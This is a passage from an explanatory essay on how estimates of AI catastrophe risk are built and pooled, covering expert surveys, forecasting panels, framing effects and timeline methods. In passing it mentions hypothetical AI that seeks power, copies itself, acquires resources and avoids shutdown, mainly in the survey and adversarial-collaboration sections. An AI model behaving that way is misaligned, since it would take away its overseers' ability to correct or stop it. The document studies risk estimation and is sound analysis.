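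Multiplication still works if the second probability is properly conditional. If the first step has happened, AI is probably hard to control, so the second step is 82% likely, and the probability of both is 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.41. Carlsmith's probabilities are meant to be conditional in this way, but such probabilities are hard to estimate. For the fifth premise, he had to imagine a world in which companies had deployed power-seeking systems that had already done a trillion dollars of damage, and then estimate how much worse things would get. He acknowledges that people may not adjust their estimates enough.

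A catastrophe could also happen without one of the steps. Someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, for example, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith therefore treats the product of his probabilities as a lower bound, even for the kind of catastrophe he studied.

Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, objects that Carlsmith lists things that all have to go wrong, when it may be more natural to list things that all have to go right. *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* makes a similar complaint, that the report focuses on how humanity might avoid a catastrophe when it should focus on how humanity might reach a state where one is extremely unlikely. The choice can make a very large difference, because several likely successes can still combine into a low chance of safety. If safety needs five successes and each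 is 80% likely given the ones before it, the chance of safety is 33% and the risk is 67%.

In the discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, Carlsmith replies that refusing to split a claim can hide how many things it requires. This seems right, both for lists of things that must go wrong, which tend to make the risk look small, and for lists of things that must go right, which tend to make it look large. An analyst who tried both and got 5% and 67% would at least know that the estimate depended heavily on which list was used.

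### Five people, five answers

Pooling opinions raises a similar problem, because there are several ways to average them. Suppose five experts put the chance of some catastrophe at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, is 21.2%, and the median is 5%.

The geometric mean of probabilities comes from multiplying the five probabilities together and taking the fifth root, which gives 3.8%. The geometric mean of odds does the same with odds. The five answers become odds of about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.25 and 4. The fifth root of their product is 0.056, or 1 to 18, which converts back to a probability of 5.3%. (Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same answer, so some writers call this "averaging log odds".)

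Extremizing is an optional further step that pushes a pooled figure away from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power greater than one. With a power of 1.5, the pooled figure of 5.3% falls to 1.3%.

The last two columns of this table show what happens if one expert becomes more extreme.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest answer falls from 0.1% to 0.0001% | Highest answer rises from 80% to 99.9% |
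|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 21.2% | 21.2% | 25.2% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.3% | 1.4% | 14.4% |
| Geometric mean of probabilities | 3.8% | 1.0% | 4.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized by 1.5 | 1.3% | 0.2% | 6.4% |

This panel's combined estimate of the chance of catastrophe is either one in five or one in 80, depending on the rule used. The gap is wide because the answers are spread out, as they were in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, where the mean was nearly three times the median. If every answer lay between 10% and 90%, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean of odds would usually be within about three percentage points of each other.

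Geometric means of the probabilities that a catastrophe will and won't happen may not add up to 100%. The same experts' probabilities that it won't happen are 99.9%, 99%, 95%, 80% and 20%, with a geometric mean of 68%. Added to the 3.8% for catastrophe, that makes only 72%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead avoids this problem.

### Arguments for each rule

Statisticians and philosophers have argued for decades about how to pool opinions, and Elkin and Pettigrew's *Opinion Pooling* is a book on the subject. In AI forecasting, the main dispute is between the arithmetic mean of probabilities and the geometric mean of odds. The post *Average probabilities, not log odds* argues for the arithmetic mean. It gives the example of someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another and doesn't know which to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5%, and the geometric mean of odds is equivalent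 to a probability of 3.2%.

In 2021 Jaime Sevilla, who later co-founded the research group Epoch AI, argued for taking the geometric mean of odds, partly because of how it handles new evidence. Suppose an alarming incident occurs that all five experts consider four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if one isn't. Each expert multiplies their odds by four. A pollster gets 18% either by taking the geometric mean of the new odds or by updating the old pooled figure of 5.3%. The group therefore updates as one consistent person would, a property called external Bayesianity. The arithmetic mean lacks this property: averaging the experts' new probabilities gives 33%, while updating the old average of 21.2% gives 52%.

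Defenders of the arithmetic mean can reasonably reply that the incident is also evidence about the experts. The expert who said 80% found it much less surprising than the one who said 0.1%, so deserves more weight afterwards. If the pollster reweights the experts by how strongly each expected the incident, the average of their new probabilities is 52%, which matches exactly. On this view, the equal weighting that makes the geometric rule look consistent is a mistake, because it ignores what the incident showed about who was right.

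Sevilla also argues that the arithmetic mean wastes information from people who give very low probabilities. If an outsider says 10%, the arithmetic mean is about 5% whether an insider says 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 1.0% to 0.3%. That sensitivity is useful if the insider knows something, but it also lets a careless answer distort the result. A single answer of exactly zero makes the pooled figure zero. The median limits the effect of careless answers at both extremes, but it would also leave out a real discovery by the most or least worried expert.

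Geometric pooling can also depend on how the possible outcomes are divided. Suppose two experts both give extinction a 10% chance, but one gives 80% to a lesser catastrophe and 10% to neither, while the other gives 10% to a lesser catastrophe and 80% to neither. If an analyst takes the geometric mean for each of the three outcomes and rescales the results to add up to 100%, the pooled chance of extinction is 15%, higher than either expert's estimate. The arithmetic mean is 10% however finely the analyst divides the outcomes. This matters for AI because some questions cover only extinction and others include several levels of harm.

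The strongest argument for the arithmetic mean is that it leads to better decisions. Toby Ord gave an example of a choice between a certain 10 and a gamble on a prize of 500. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10%, and another puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean is about 5%, so the gamble is worth about 25 and is the better choice. The geometric mean of odds gives about 1%, which makes the gamble worth only about 5. If the second expert instead says one in a billion, the geometric mean makes the gamble worth less than the certain 10 even when the prize is a thousand times larger, although the first expert still sees a 10% chance of winning. Ord also imagines two surveyors who inspect a holiday flat. One puts the chance that it collapses tonight at 50%, and the other puts it at practically zero. Nobody sensible would sleep there, but the flat counts as safe under the geometric mean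 of odds.

The same reasoning applies to expected losses from AI. If each of the five experts is equally likely to be right, the expected loss is 21.2% of the loss a catastrophe would cause, and about three-quarters of it comes from the expert who said 80%. A government that used 5.3% would underestimate its expected loss by a factor of four.

Ord doesn't think the arithmetic mean of probabilities is always right, either. If two experts put an institution's yearly chance of failure at 10% and 0.1%, they expect it to last 10 and 1,000 years. Those lifespans average 505 years, but averaging the probabilities first gives about 20 years. Ord advises working out the consequences under each estimate and then combining the results.

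In a later post, Sevilla partly agreed, recommending the arithmetic mean when the estimates come from models whose assumptions can't all be true, and the geometric mean of odds when each expert has already weighed everyone's arguments. Famous p(doom)s look more like the first case. Yudkowsky and Yann LeCun disagree because they have incompatible theories of how AI will behave, which favours the arithmetic mean, at least for someone deciding how much to spend on protection.

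### Tests on questions with known answers

Ville Satopää and colleagues compared pooling rules in 2014, using answers from 1,300 forecasters to 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds was more accurate than the arithmetic mean or the median, and moving the pooled probability closer to 0 or 1 (extremizing) improved accuracy further.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum then tested the rules on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. On a logarithmic score where lower is better, the arithmetic mean got 0.438, the median 0.417 and the geometric mean of odds about 0.41. Giving more weight to recent forecasts improved these scores to 0.392, 0.380 and 0.370. Each improvement was larger than the gap between the best and worst unweighted scores.

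Extremizing did less well in this test. A power of 2.5 worsened the logarithmic score, though a later trial with 1.5 improved it. Metaculus users had been too cautious before 2020 and much less so afterwards, so a power chosen to fit old questions could easily make forecasts on new ones too extreme. The theorists Eric Neyman and Tim Roughgarden derived a value of about 1.73 for large groups, assuming that each extra forecaster adds less information than the one before.

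Their method also pushes the pooled figure away from a starting estimate that the forecasters share, rather than away from 50%, and for rare events this can reverse the direction of the adjustment. If the five experts all started at 1% before looking at their own evidence, their pooled 5.3% means that the evidence raised their estimate. Extremizing with a power of 1.5 should then raise it further, to 11.5%, instead of lowering it to 1.3%. Nobody knows the right starting estimate for a catastrophe caused by AI.

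Like the Metaculus forecast on Ukraine, these results are weak evidence about extinction. Accuracy contests also don't measure how much harm a mistake would do, so a pooled forecast can score well on hundreds of ordinary questions while badly underestimating the one event that matters most.

### Experts who share their evidence

The usual reason for extremizing is that different experts know different things. Suppose five people start at 1%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 5%. Each piece multiplies the odds by about 5.2. If the pieces are independent, someone who knew all five would multiply the odds by 5.2 five times and reach 97%. But if all five people read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence, and the right answer is still 5%.

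Five identical estimates of 5% look the same whether the five people had separate evidence or relied on the same report. Anyone who treats the estimates as independent when they share a source counts that report five times. An ordinary average would still be 5%, but it could mislead, because agreement among many people makes a figure look more precise than it is. If the errors in people's estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the average of 100 estimates is only about as reliable as the average of two independent ones.

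AI risk estimates share many sources, because the people who make them often read the same forums, work for a small number of organisations and use the same arguments. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being worried about it. Ten of the researchers who reviewed his report filled in his six steps with their own numbers. Their estimates are useful, but they can't show whether those were the right steps.

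No averaging rule can tell from the numbers alone whether forecasters have different evidence, as a card puzzle from Ord shows. A dealer gives a jack, a queen and a king to three players, one card each, and the king wins. Two players look at their own cards, and each says the third player has a 50% chance of winning. Neither can have the king, since a player who did would have said zero. The third player is therefore certain to win, but every kind of average of the two estimates gives 50%.

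### The 1.6% estimate

In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropy, offered prizes for essays that changed its estimates of AI risk. It put the chance of catastrophe at about 15% if someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people, and said that 3% would be a major change. *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry by the health economist Alex Bates, arrived at 1.6%.

Bates surveyed 42 people from online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom called themselves at least somewhat expert. They answered a version of Carlsmith's questions that assumed AGI would exist and left out deliberate misuse. Their average answers for the six steps were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. When asked directly for the overall risk, they gave an average of 23.2%.

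To get 1.6%, Bates wrote a program that picked one respondent's answer at random for the first step, another's for the second, and so on, then multiplied the six answers. It did this 5,000 times. About half of the products were below 3%, and around 5% were above 50%. Taking the geometric mean of their odds gave 1.6%.

The products are lopsided because one low answer can make the whole product low. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% give 1.3%, and even a sixth step at 100% wouldn't raise it. Bates concludes that "means are misleading" when people are this uncertain, and borrows the method from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord about why humans see no aliens. If a coin toss decided whether the universe held ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance of none.

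Commenters pointed out that 1.6% can't be the overall chance of catastrophe. In 7.6% of Bates's simulations the risk was above 35%. If the simulations are possible worlds, those alone contribute at least 2.7% to the overall chance (0.076 × 0.35). The overall chance has to be the arithmetic mean of the simulations, which was 9.6%.

Another objection was that mixing different people's answers removes the correlations between each person's answers. Suppose Aida gives 10% for each of six steps and Bjorn gives 99%. Aida's product is one in a million, Bjorn's is 94%, and the average of the two is 47%. If a program picks each step's answer from Aida or Bjorn at random, the average product is only 2.6%, because most of the draws combine some of Aida's low answers with some of Bjorn's high ones. Bates replied that the correlations between real respondents' answers were fairly small, and reported the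 result of keeping each person's six answers together.

| Pooling rule | Answers mixed between people | Each person's answers kept together |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| Arithmetic mean | 9.6% | 17.3% |

Changing the pooling rule raises the estimate by a factor of six or more, while keeping the answers together raises it by less than a factor of two. So the low headline figure comes mostly from the geometric mean of odds, and only partly from the simulation that Bates presents as the new idea. The figure also depends on a few extreme respondents. When Bates removed the top and bottom tenth of the answers to each step, it rose from 1.6% to about 7%.

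Bates answered that the spread matters more than any single figure, and that funders should spend more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. This is sound advice for the same reason that the audit was worth paying for when the government relied on Sam. But half of the simulations falling below 3% does not mean the real risk has a 50% chance of being below 3%, because the simulations are combinations of survey answers. Respondents who were all certain of a middling risk could have given the same answers as respondents who were torn between two extremes.

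For some decisions the dispute hardly matters. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculate what a planner acting for all of humanity would pay to reduce the risk of extinction by AI, and find that even a low probability justifies large spending on safety. A funder who accepts their model should spend heavily whether the figure is 1.6% or 9.6%. But a government that would stop a project only if the risk were above 5% would let it continue at 1.6% and stop it at 9.6%, even though both figures come from the same 42 people's answers.

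## Surveys and forecasting panels: how far the figures move with the question

Bates's 1.6% came from 42 people who each answered one set of questions once. Larger surveys put several versions of a question to hundreds or thousands of people, which shows how much the answers vary when only the question changes.

The most recent large example is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives results from the panel's ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, people whose forecasts in past tournaments were unusually accurate. LEAP's *AI for Science* (2025) describes a round from the year before, in which 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public took part. The largest group of experts in that round was staff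 of policy think tanks, and the rest were computer scientists, economists and people from industry.

### One panel, from 0.08% to 62%

The ninth round defined an AI-related global catastrophe as AI directly causing the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median expert gave these probabilities.

| Assumed AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
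|---|---|---|---|
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute describes the risk as roughly five times as high in the rapid scenario. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the risk is more than twelve times as high.

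The figures in the top row therefore include a guess about how fast AI will improve. Someone who accepted the experts' two conditional figures for 2050 and thought there was a one-in-four chance of rapid progress, and slow progress otherwise, would arrive at 2%. Someone who accepted the same two figures but was sure of rapid progress would say 5%.

The same experts gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, 31 times the 2% they gave for a global catastrophe by the same date. A headline could accurately report this panel's estimate of the chance of "AI disaster" as either 2% or 62%, depending on which event counts as a disaster.

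An event can qualify under that question by reaching either threshold, and the one for deaths is much easier to reach. A single train crash can kill 50 people, while $100 billion is the damage from a very destructive hurricane. The panel mostly expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, followed by military systems. If one does happen, experts and superforecasters both give a one in four chance that it comes by 2031 and a one in two chance that it comes by 2035. This forecast can be checked fairly soon, unlike a forecast of extinction.

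Forecasters have more trouble with the phrase "caused by AI". If a faulty AI warning system started a nuclear war, some forecasters would blame AI for the deaths, and others would blame nuclear weapons. When asked to assume rapid progress, the median expert attributed about two-thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI. Those who gave a high share wrote that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it, while those who gave a low share treated the other routes as separate. Two forecasters could therefore expect the same wars and epidemics and still report different levels of AI risk.

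The institute has itself misdescribed one of its results. In an earlier round, it asked panelists to estimate what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI most closely resembled a particular scenario. The average expert's answer for one scenario was 23%, which the institute first presented as the scenario's probability. The two differ because a forecaster can be certain that opinion will split 77 to 23. The institute corrected the wording in late 2025 after readers objected.

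### AI models as forecasters

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the dashboard of AI forecasts that Harford discussed as a way to make warnings more checkable. The *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) runs its forecasts weekly. Four AI models each choose their own web searches, read what they find, and submit probabilities with a short rationale and their main sources. The headline figure is the median of the four forecasts.

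The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives the models' 10 September probabilities of an AI-caused global catastrophe as 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 figure is three times the LEAP experts' figure for a similar definition. Harford quoted a reading of under 5% for 2050, so the headline figure can differ by a percentage point or more between readings.

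For 2050, the four models' estimates ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra), with a headline median of 6%. The median of four numbers is the average of the middle two, which here came from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Since neither was above 7.5%, both must have been at least 4.5%. Three of the estimates were therefore fairly close together, and Opus 5's was far below them. The median would still have been 6% if Opus 5's estimate had been one in a billion.

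The agreement of the other three is weak evidence. Two companies built all four models, which presumably learned from much of the same text. The models also search the same web, where they may well find LEAP's results and lists of famous p(doom)s. Like the experts in the last section who had all read the same report, they probably did not reach their figures independently.

AIRO also covers smaller harms, and its thresholds show how arbitrary a definition of "harm" can be. One is set at 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, which equates a death with $2.2 million, while LEAP's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion equates a death with $2 billion. A cyberattack would surely reach AIRO's $220 billion more easily than its 100,000 deaths. Shortening either question to its death toll therefore changes it, and the Forecasting Research Institute warns readers that AIRO's figures for smaller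 harms are not forecasts of deaths alone.

To show that forecasts vary wildly, the launch announcement contrasts LEAP's 0.3% and 2% with Dario Amodei's 25%. It misdescribes his figure as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, although his quoted answer mentioned neither extinction nor a deadline. Some of the gap between Amodei and LEAP's experts is real disagreement, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

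### Four wordings for AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of wording in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In the AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers in autumn 2023, they gave respondents one of three questions about the probability of human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity.

| What brings it about | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
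|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The median doubled in the second row, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways advances in AI could end humanity and so can't be more likely than all of them together. Each respondent saw only one version, so no individual was inconsistent. The same two wordings also produced medians of 5% and 10% in 2022, so the difference is probably not luck. A likely explanation is that naming a mechanism makes the event easier to imagine, an effect psychologists know from many other topics. People also like round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move a median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about three points.

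Adding a deadline of 100 years should lower the estimate, but it hardly did. Perhaps most of these researchers think any danger will come within a century, or perhaps they didn't pay much attention to the deadline.

Answers varied widely under all three wordings. In the first row the median is 5%, so the middle half of the answers starts somewhere between zero and 5%. It ends 19 points higher, which means that a quarter of the researchers gave roughly 20% or more. "The typical AI researcher says 5%" is true, but it leaves out that quarter, whose estimates were at least about four times the median.

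In a fourth question, Grace and colleagues asked respondents to assume that machines able to do every task better than human workers will exist, and to divide 100% among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. Extinction was the example of an extremely bad effect. The mean for that category was 9%, with a median of 5%. This mean was well below those for the other three questions, even though both the assumption and the broader category should push the estimate up. Respondents may give the worst outcome a lower probability when they must also assign probabilities to the good ones.

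Across the four questions, the share of researchers who gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome on the scale of extinction ranged from 38% to 51%, so an advocate can accurately report "about half of AI researchers" and an opponent "just over a third". The response rate was 15%, and researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher figures, so the results also depend on who chose to reply. Grace and colleagues treat the framing effects as evidence against the forecasts' accuracy and say researchers' predictions should not be seen as a reliable guide to the truth.

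The audience can matter even more than the wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put the first of these questions to people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026 and got a median of 50%, ten times the researchers' median of 5%. The 89 people in the sample had chosen to attend an event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin and Soares also asked respondents to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and replaced the free answer with seven ranges, six of which lay above 5%.

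After a short talk by Soares and about 45 minutes of discussion, the median rose from 50% to 70%. The mean rose by only six points, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. The median rose so much because it could only move to the middle of the next range. Newcomers to the subject moved most, by 12 points on average. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, two lowered their answers and none raised them. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt social pressure to give a higher answer after hearing a speaker argue for one.

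### Percentages or odds

In an experiment with the public, a change of format cut the median answer by a factor of about 600,000, the largest effect of this kind. Karger describes the experiment in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris (2024).

Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for the probability, as a percentage, that humanity would be extinct by 2100. The median was 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction by AI. The researchers then gave people from the same sample a list of ten reference events with their odds, such as a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), a person being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians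 fell to 1 in 15 million for any cause and 1 in 30 million for AI.

With about eight billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 160 million lives, and a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government that weighs costs and benefits would treat the first as an emergency and the second as a minor hazard.

One explanation is that most people don't distinguish between small probabilities. A request for a percentage suggests a whole number between 1 and 99, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but very unlikely says 1% or 2%. Given the list, the same person can see that 2% is thousands of times the risk of dying by lightning, which is higher than they meant.

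But the list also pulls answers down. When the researchers removed the lowest probabilities from it, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have been trying to say "as unlikely as anything you can think of", in which case neither of their answers usefully measures a belief about AI. The experiment also changed both the format and the examples. Testing one version with the same examples in percentages, and another with odds but only common events such as dice rolls, would show which change affected the answers.

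By September 2024, when Rodriguez and Harris published the interview, the institute hadn't tried this on experts or superforecasters. Their answers would probably change less, since they are used to small probabilities and many had already thought about the subject. A much smaller change would still matter, since a hundredfold drop would turn an expert's 3% into 0.03%. The institute was also running an experiment, led by its collaborator Pavel Atanasov, to find better ways to ask. Researchers can test question formats on rare events with known frequencies, such as deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators. The first few hundred answers suggested that some formats produce more accurate estimates.

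### When people discuss a single question

When people give different answers to the same question, its wording can't explain the disagreement. The institute has twice brought such people together to see whether discussion would narrow their differences.

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, superforecasters and specialists in several dangers, including AI and nuclear war, gave private estimates, debated them online in teams and then gave final ones. Cash prizes went to participants whose teammates rated their comments and explanations most useful. The median superforecaster's estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 0.5% to 0.38%, and the median AI expert's fell from 6% to 3%.

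The gap halved if one subtracts the figures, from 5.5 points to 2.6. As a ratio it only fell from twelvefold to eightfold. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that persuasion was "largely a wash", and that news about AI at the time might explain the experts' lower figure. In some exchanges an expert cited Toby Ord's book, a superforecaster asked why one philosopher's opinion should count as evidence, and neither got any further. (Karger at one point recalls the final figures for AI as 1% and 6%, which were the medians for extinction from all causes.)

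The medians hide much larger disagreements within each group. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the 29 AI experts gave estimates between one in a thousand and near certainty.

The gap between the groups also depended on the event. For extinction from any cause by 2100, the specialists' median was 6% and the superforecasters' 1%. For the death of at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 20% and 9%, so the gap narrowed from sixfold to about twofold. In LEAP's 2026 question about 50 deaths or $100 billion, superforecasters gave the higher figure, 70% against the experts' 62%. On this evidence, superforecasters, who have a reputation for worrying less about AI, are mainly more sceptical about the most extreme outcomes.

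For its second attempt, in April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute picked people because they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes eight weeks of work by 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and people in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned group. Participants read, wrote, argued over video calls and learned to summarise each other's positions well. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

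The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, which was still more than 160 times the sceptics' figure. Many participants said that the project's arguments weren't the reason they had changed their estimates.

The participants also looked for questions that would settle the matter by 2030. One of the best was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. One of the top questions was expected to close only about 5% of the gap. A positive finding would move the sceptics from 0.1% to 1%, according to Karger, but they put the chance of one at about 1%.

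The two groups gave much closer estimates when the question covered the next 1,000 years instead of the years to 2100, and a wider set of outcomes that included huge falls in population or very low human well-being. The concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Because both the deadline and the outcomes changed, it isn't certain which mattered more, but timing clearly mattered a great deal. The concerned group put the chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 at 88%, and the sceptics put it at 90%. But the concerned group's median year for AI replacing humans as the main force deciding what happens in the world was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

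Someone can give a p(doom) as low as 0.12% by 2100 without thinking AI is safe. Many of these sceptics regarded their own figures as worryingly high, and their longer-range answers suggest that they expect serious trouble, but much later.

The Forecasting Research Institute attributes the remaining disagreement to broader differences in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones.

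*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a similar division in a survey that asked for agreement with statements instead of probabilities. Of 1,090 people contacted, 111 answered, mostly academic researchers. Their beliefs fell into two clusters. Respondents in one saw AI as a tool without goals of its own that people can always switch off, and thought warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Those in the other believed advanced AI will develop drives to preserve itself and gain control.

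Even on Field's simple scale, the wording affects how worried the experts appear. About 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated. Since these add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views are compatible, but a newspaper that reported only the first would make the experts look much more worried than one that reported only the second.

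Field also asked respondents how well they knew certain ideas from AI safety. About 63% knew at most the name of "instrumental convergence", the argument that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. The least concerned respondents knew such ideas least well, and Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the concepts.

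This may help with newcomers, who were also the people most affected by the Harvard talk. It is a weaker explanation of why experts disagree. People who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so their concern could cause their familiarity. Only about ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship programme where Field did the work. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration spent a median of 80 hours with the arguments and understood them, but barely changed their estimates.

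### Accuracy

These surveys are good evidence of how much people disagree and how much their answers depend on the wording. They can't show that any of the answers is right, because AI has never caused a global catastrophe and there is nothing to score the forecasts against. The nearest substitute is the same forecasters' record on questions that have been settled.

The Forecasting Research Institute scored 38 shorter-term questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public, but both underestimated AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares more recent forecasts with 18 months of results and finds the same error among superforecasters and AI experts. Superforecasters were furthest off, AI experts were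 somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Experts on the LEAP panel say that rapid AI progress makes a catastrophe by 2050 five times as likely as slow progress does. If they have again underestimated how fast AI will improve, their unconditional 2% is too low by their own reasoning and should be closer to 5%. But this corrects only their view of AI progress, and the 5% could still be far too high or too low.

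Short-term scores may also fail to separate people who are worried about AI from those who aren't. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that people who disagreed about the risk had made surprisingly similar forecasts for the next few years. A flat line and the start of an exponential curve look much the same, so both groups can score well for years before it becomes clear which was right.

AI forecasters have the same problem. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, and the Forecasting Research Institute cites this result on its own test as a reason to take AIRO seriously. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, agrees that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but thinks researchers still need to learn how quickly this success fades on unusual ones, including conditional forecasts. AIRO consists largely of unusual questions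 about events that have never happened, in some cases decades ahead, and some of its forecasts are conditional.

Karger advises people who need a number anyway to try several. Matt Clancy did this in a study of whether the benefits of faster scientific progress outweigh the dangers, and parts of his answer depended on whether he used the superforecasters' estimates or the experts'. Karger thinks this is the most useful thing to do with such forecasts because it shows whether the dispute between the groups affects a conclusion. In his view, people should be less confident in a conclusion that doesn't hold at both 0.3% and 3%.

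## Date forecasts: what a median year hides

The sceptics and the concerned forecasters in the adversarial collaboration roughly agreed on how likely AI was to surpass people this century, but they were about four centuries apart on when it would replace humans as the main force in the world. Because so much depends on timing, many forecasters publish a date. This is usually a timeline median, the year by which they think the event is 50% likely to have happened.

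### From one person's guesses to a year

Some people calculate a year instead of simply naming one. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a small group that forecasts AI progress, published a simple method for estimating when the "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

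The method starts from how much AI already speeds up the company's programmers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a group member who used to work at OpenAI, thought they worked twice as fast with AI, a gain of 1 over their normal speed. He estimated that this gain doubles every five months and that an Automated Coder would mean working about 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time nearer three and a half months, which would give November 2027. A doubling time of seven months would give early 2029.

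A forecaster who is unsure of all three inputs can have a computer draw values for them many times and record the resulting date each time. The median is the date by which half of the runs have reached the milestone. The group's members then adjust the result by judgement. Brendan Halstead thought the group's full model was too confident. It gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, so he lowered these to 60% and 80%.

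### From a survey to a year

A survey has to build each person's curve from very few answers. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked half of their respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half for the chance within 10, 20 and (for the main question) 40 years. They then fitted a smooth rising curve from the gamma distribution family to each person's three points, and averaged the curves' heights in each year. The pooled median is the year when that average reaches 50%.

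A gamma curve has two parameters, so it can match two of a respondent's three points but usually misses the third. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) gives the example of a respondent who saw a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible ones that match all three points, and the pooled result barely changed.

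The median year depends heavily on how the question is asked. Grace and colleagues asked when machines will be able to do every task. Respondents who had to supply years put a 50% chance at 2040, 17 years away, while those who had to supply probabilities put it at 2057, 34 years away. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the researchers weighted them equally to get the well-known forecast of 2047.

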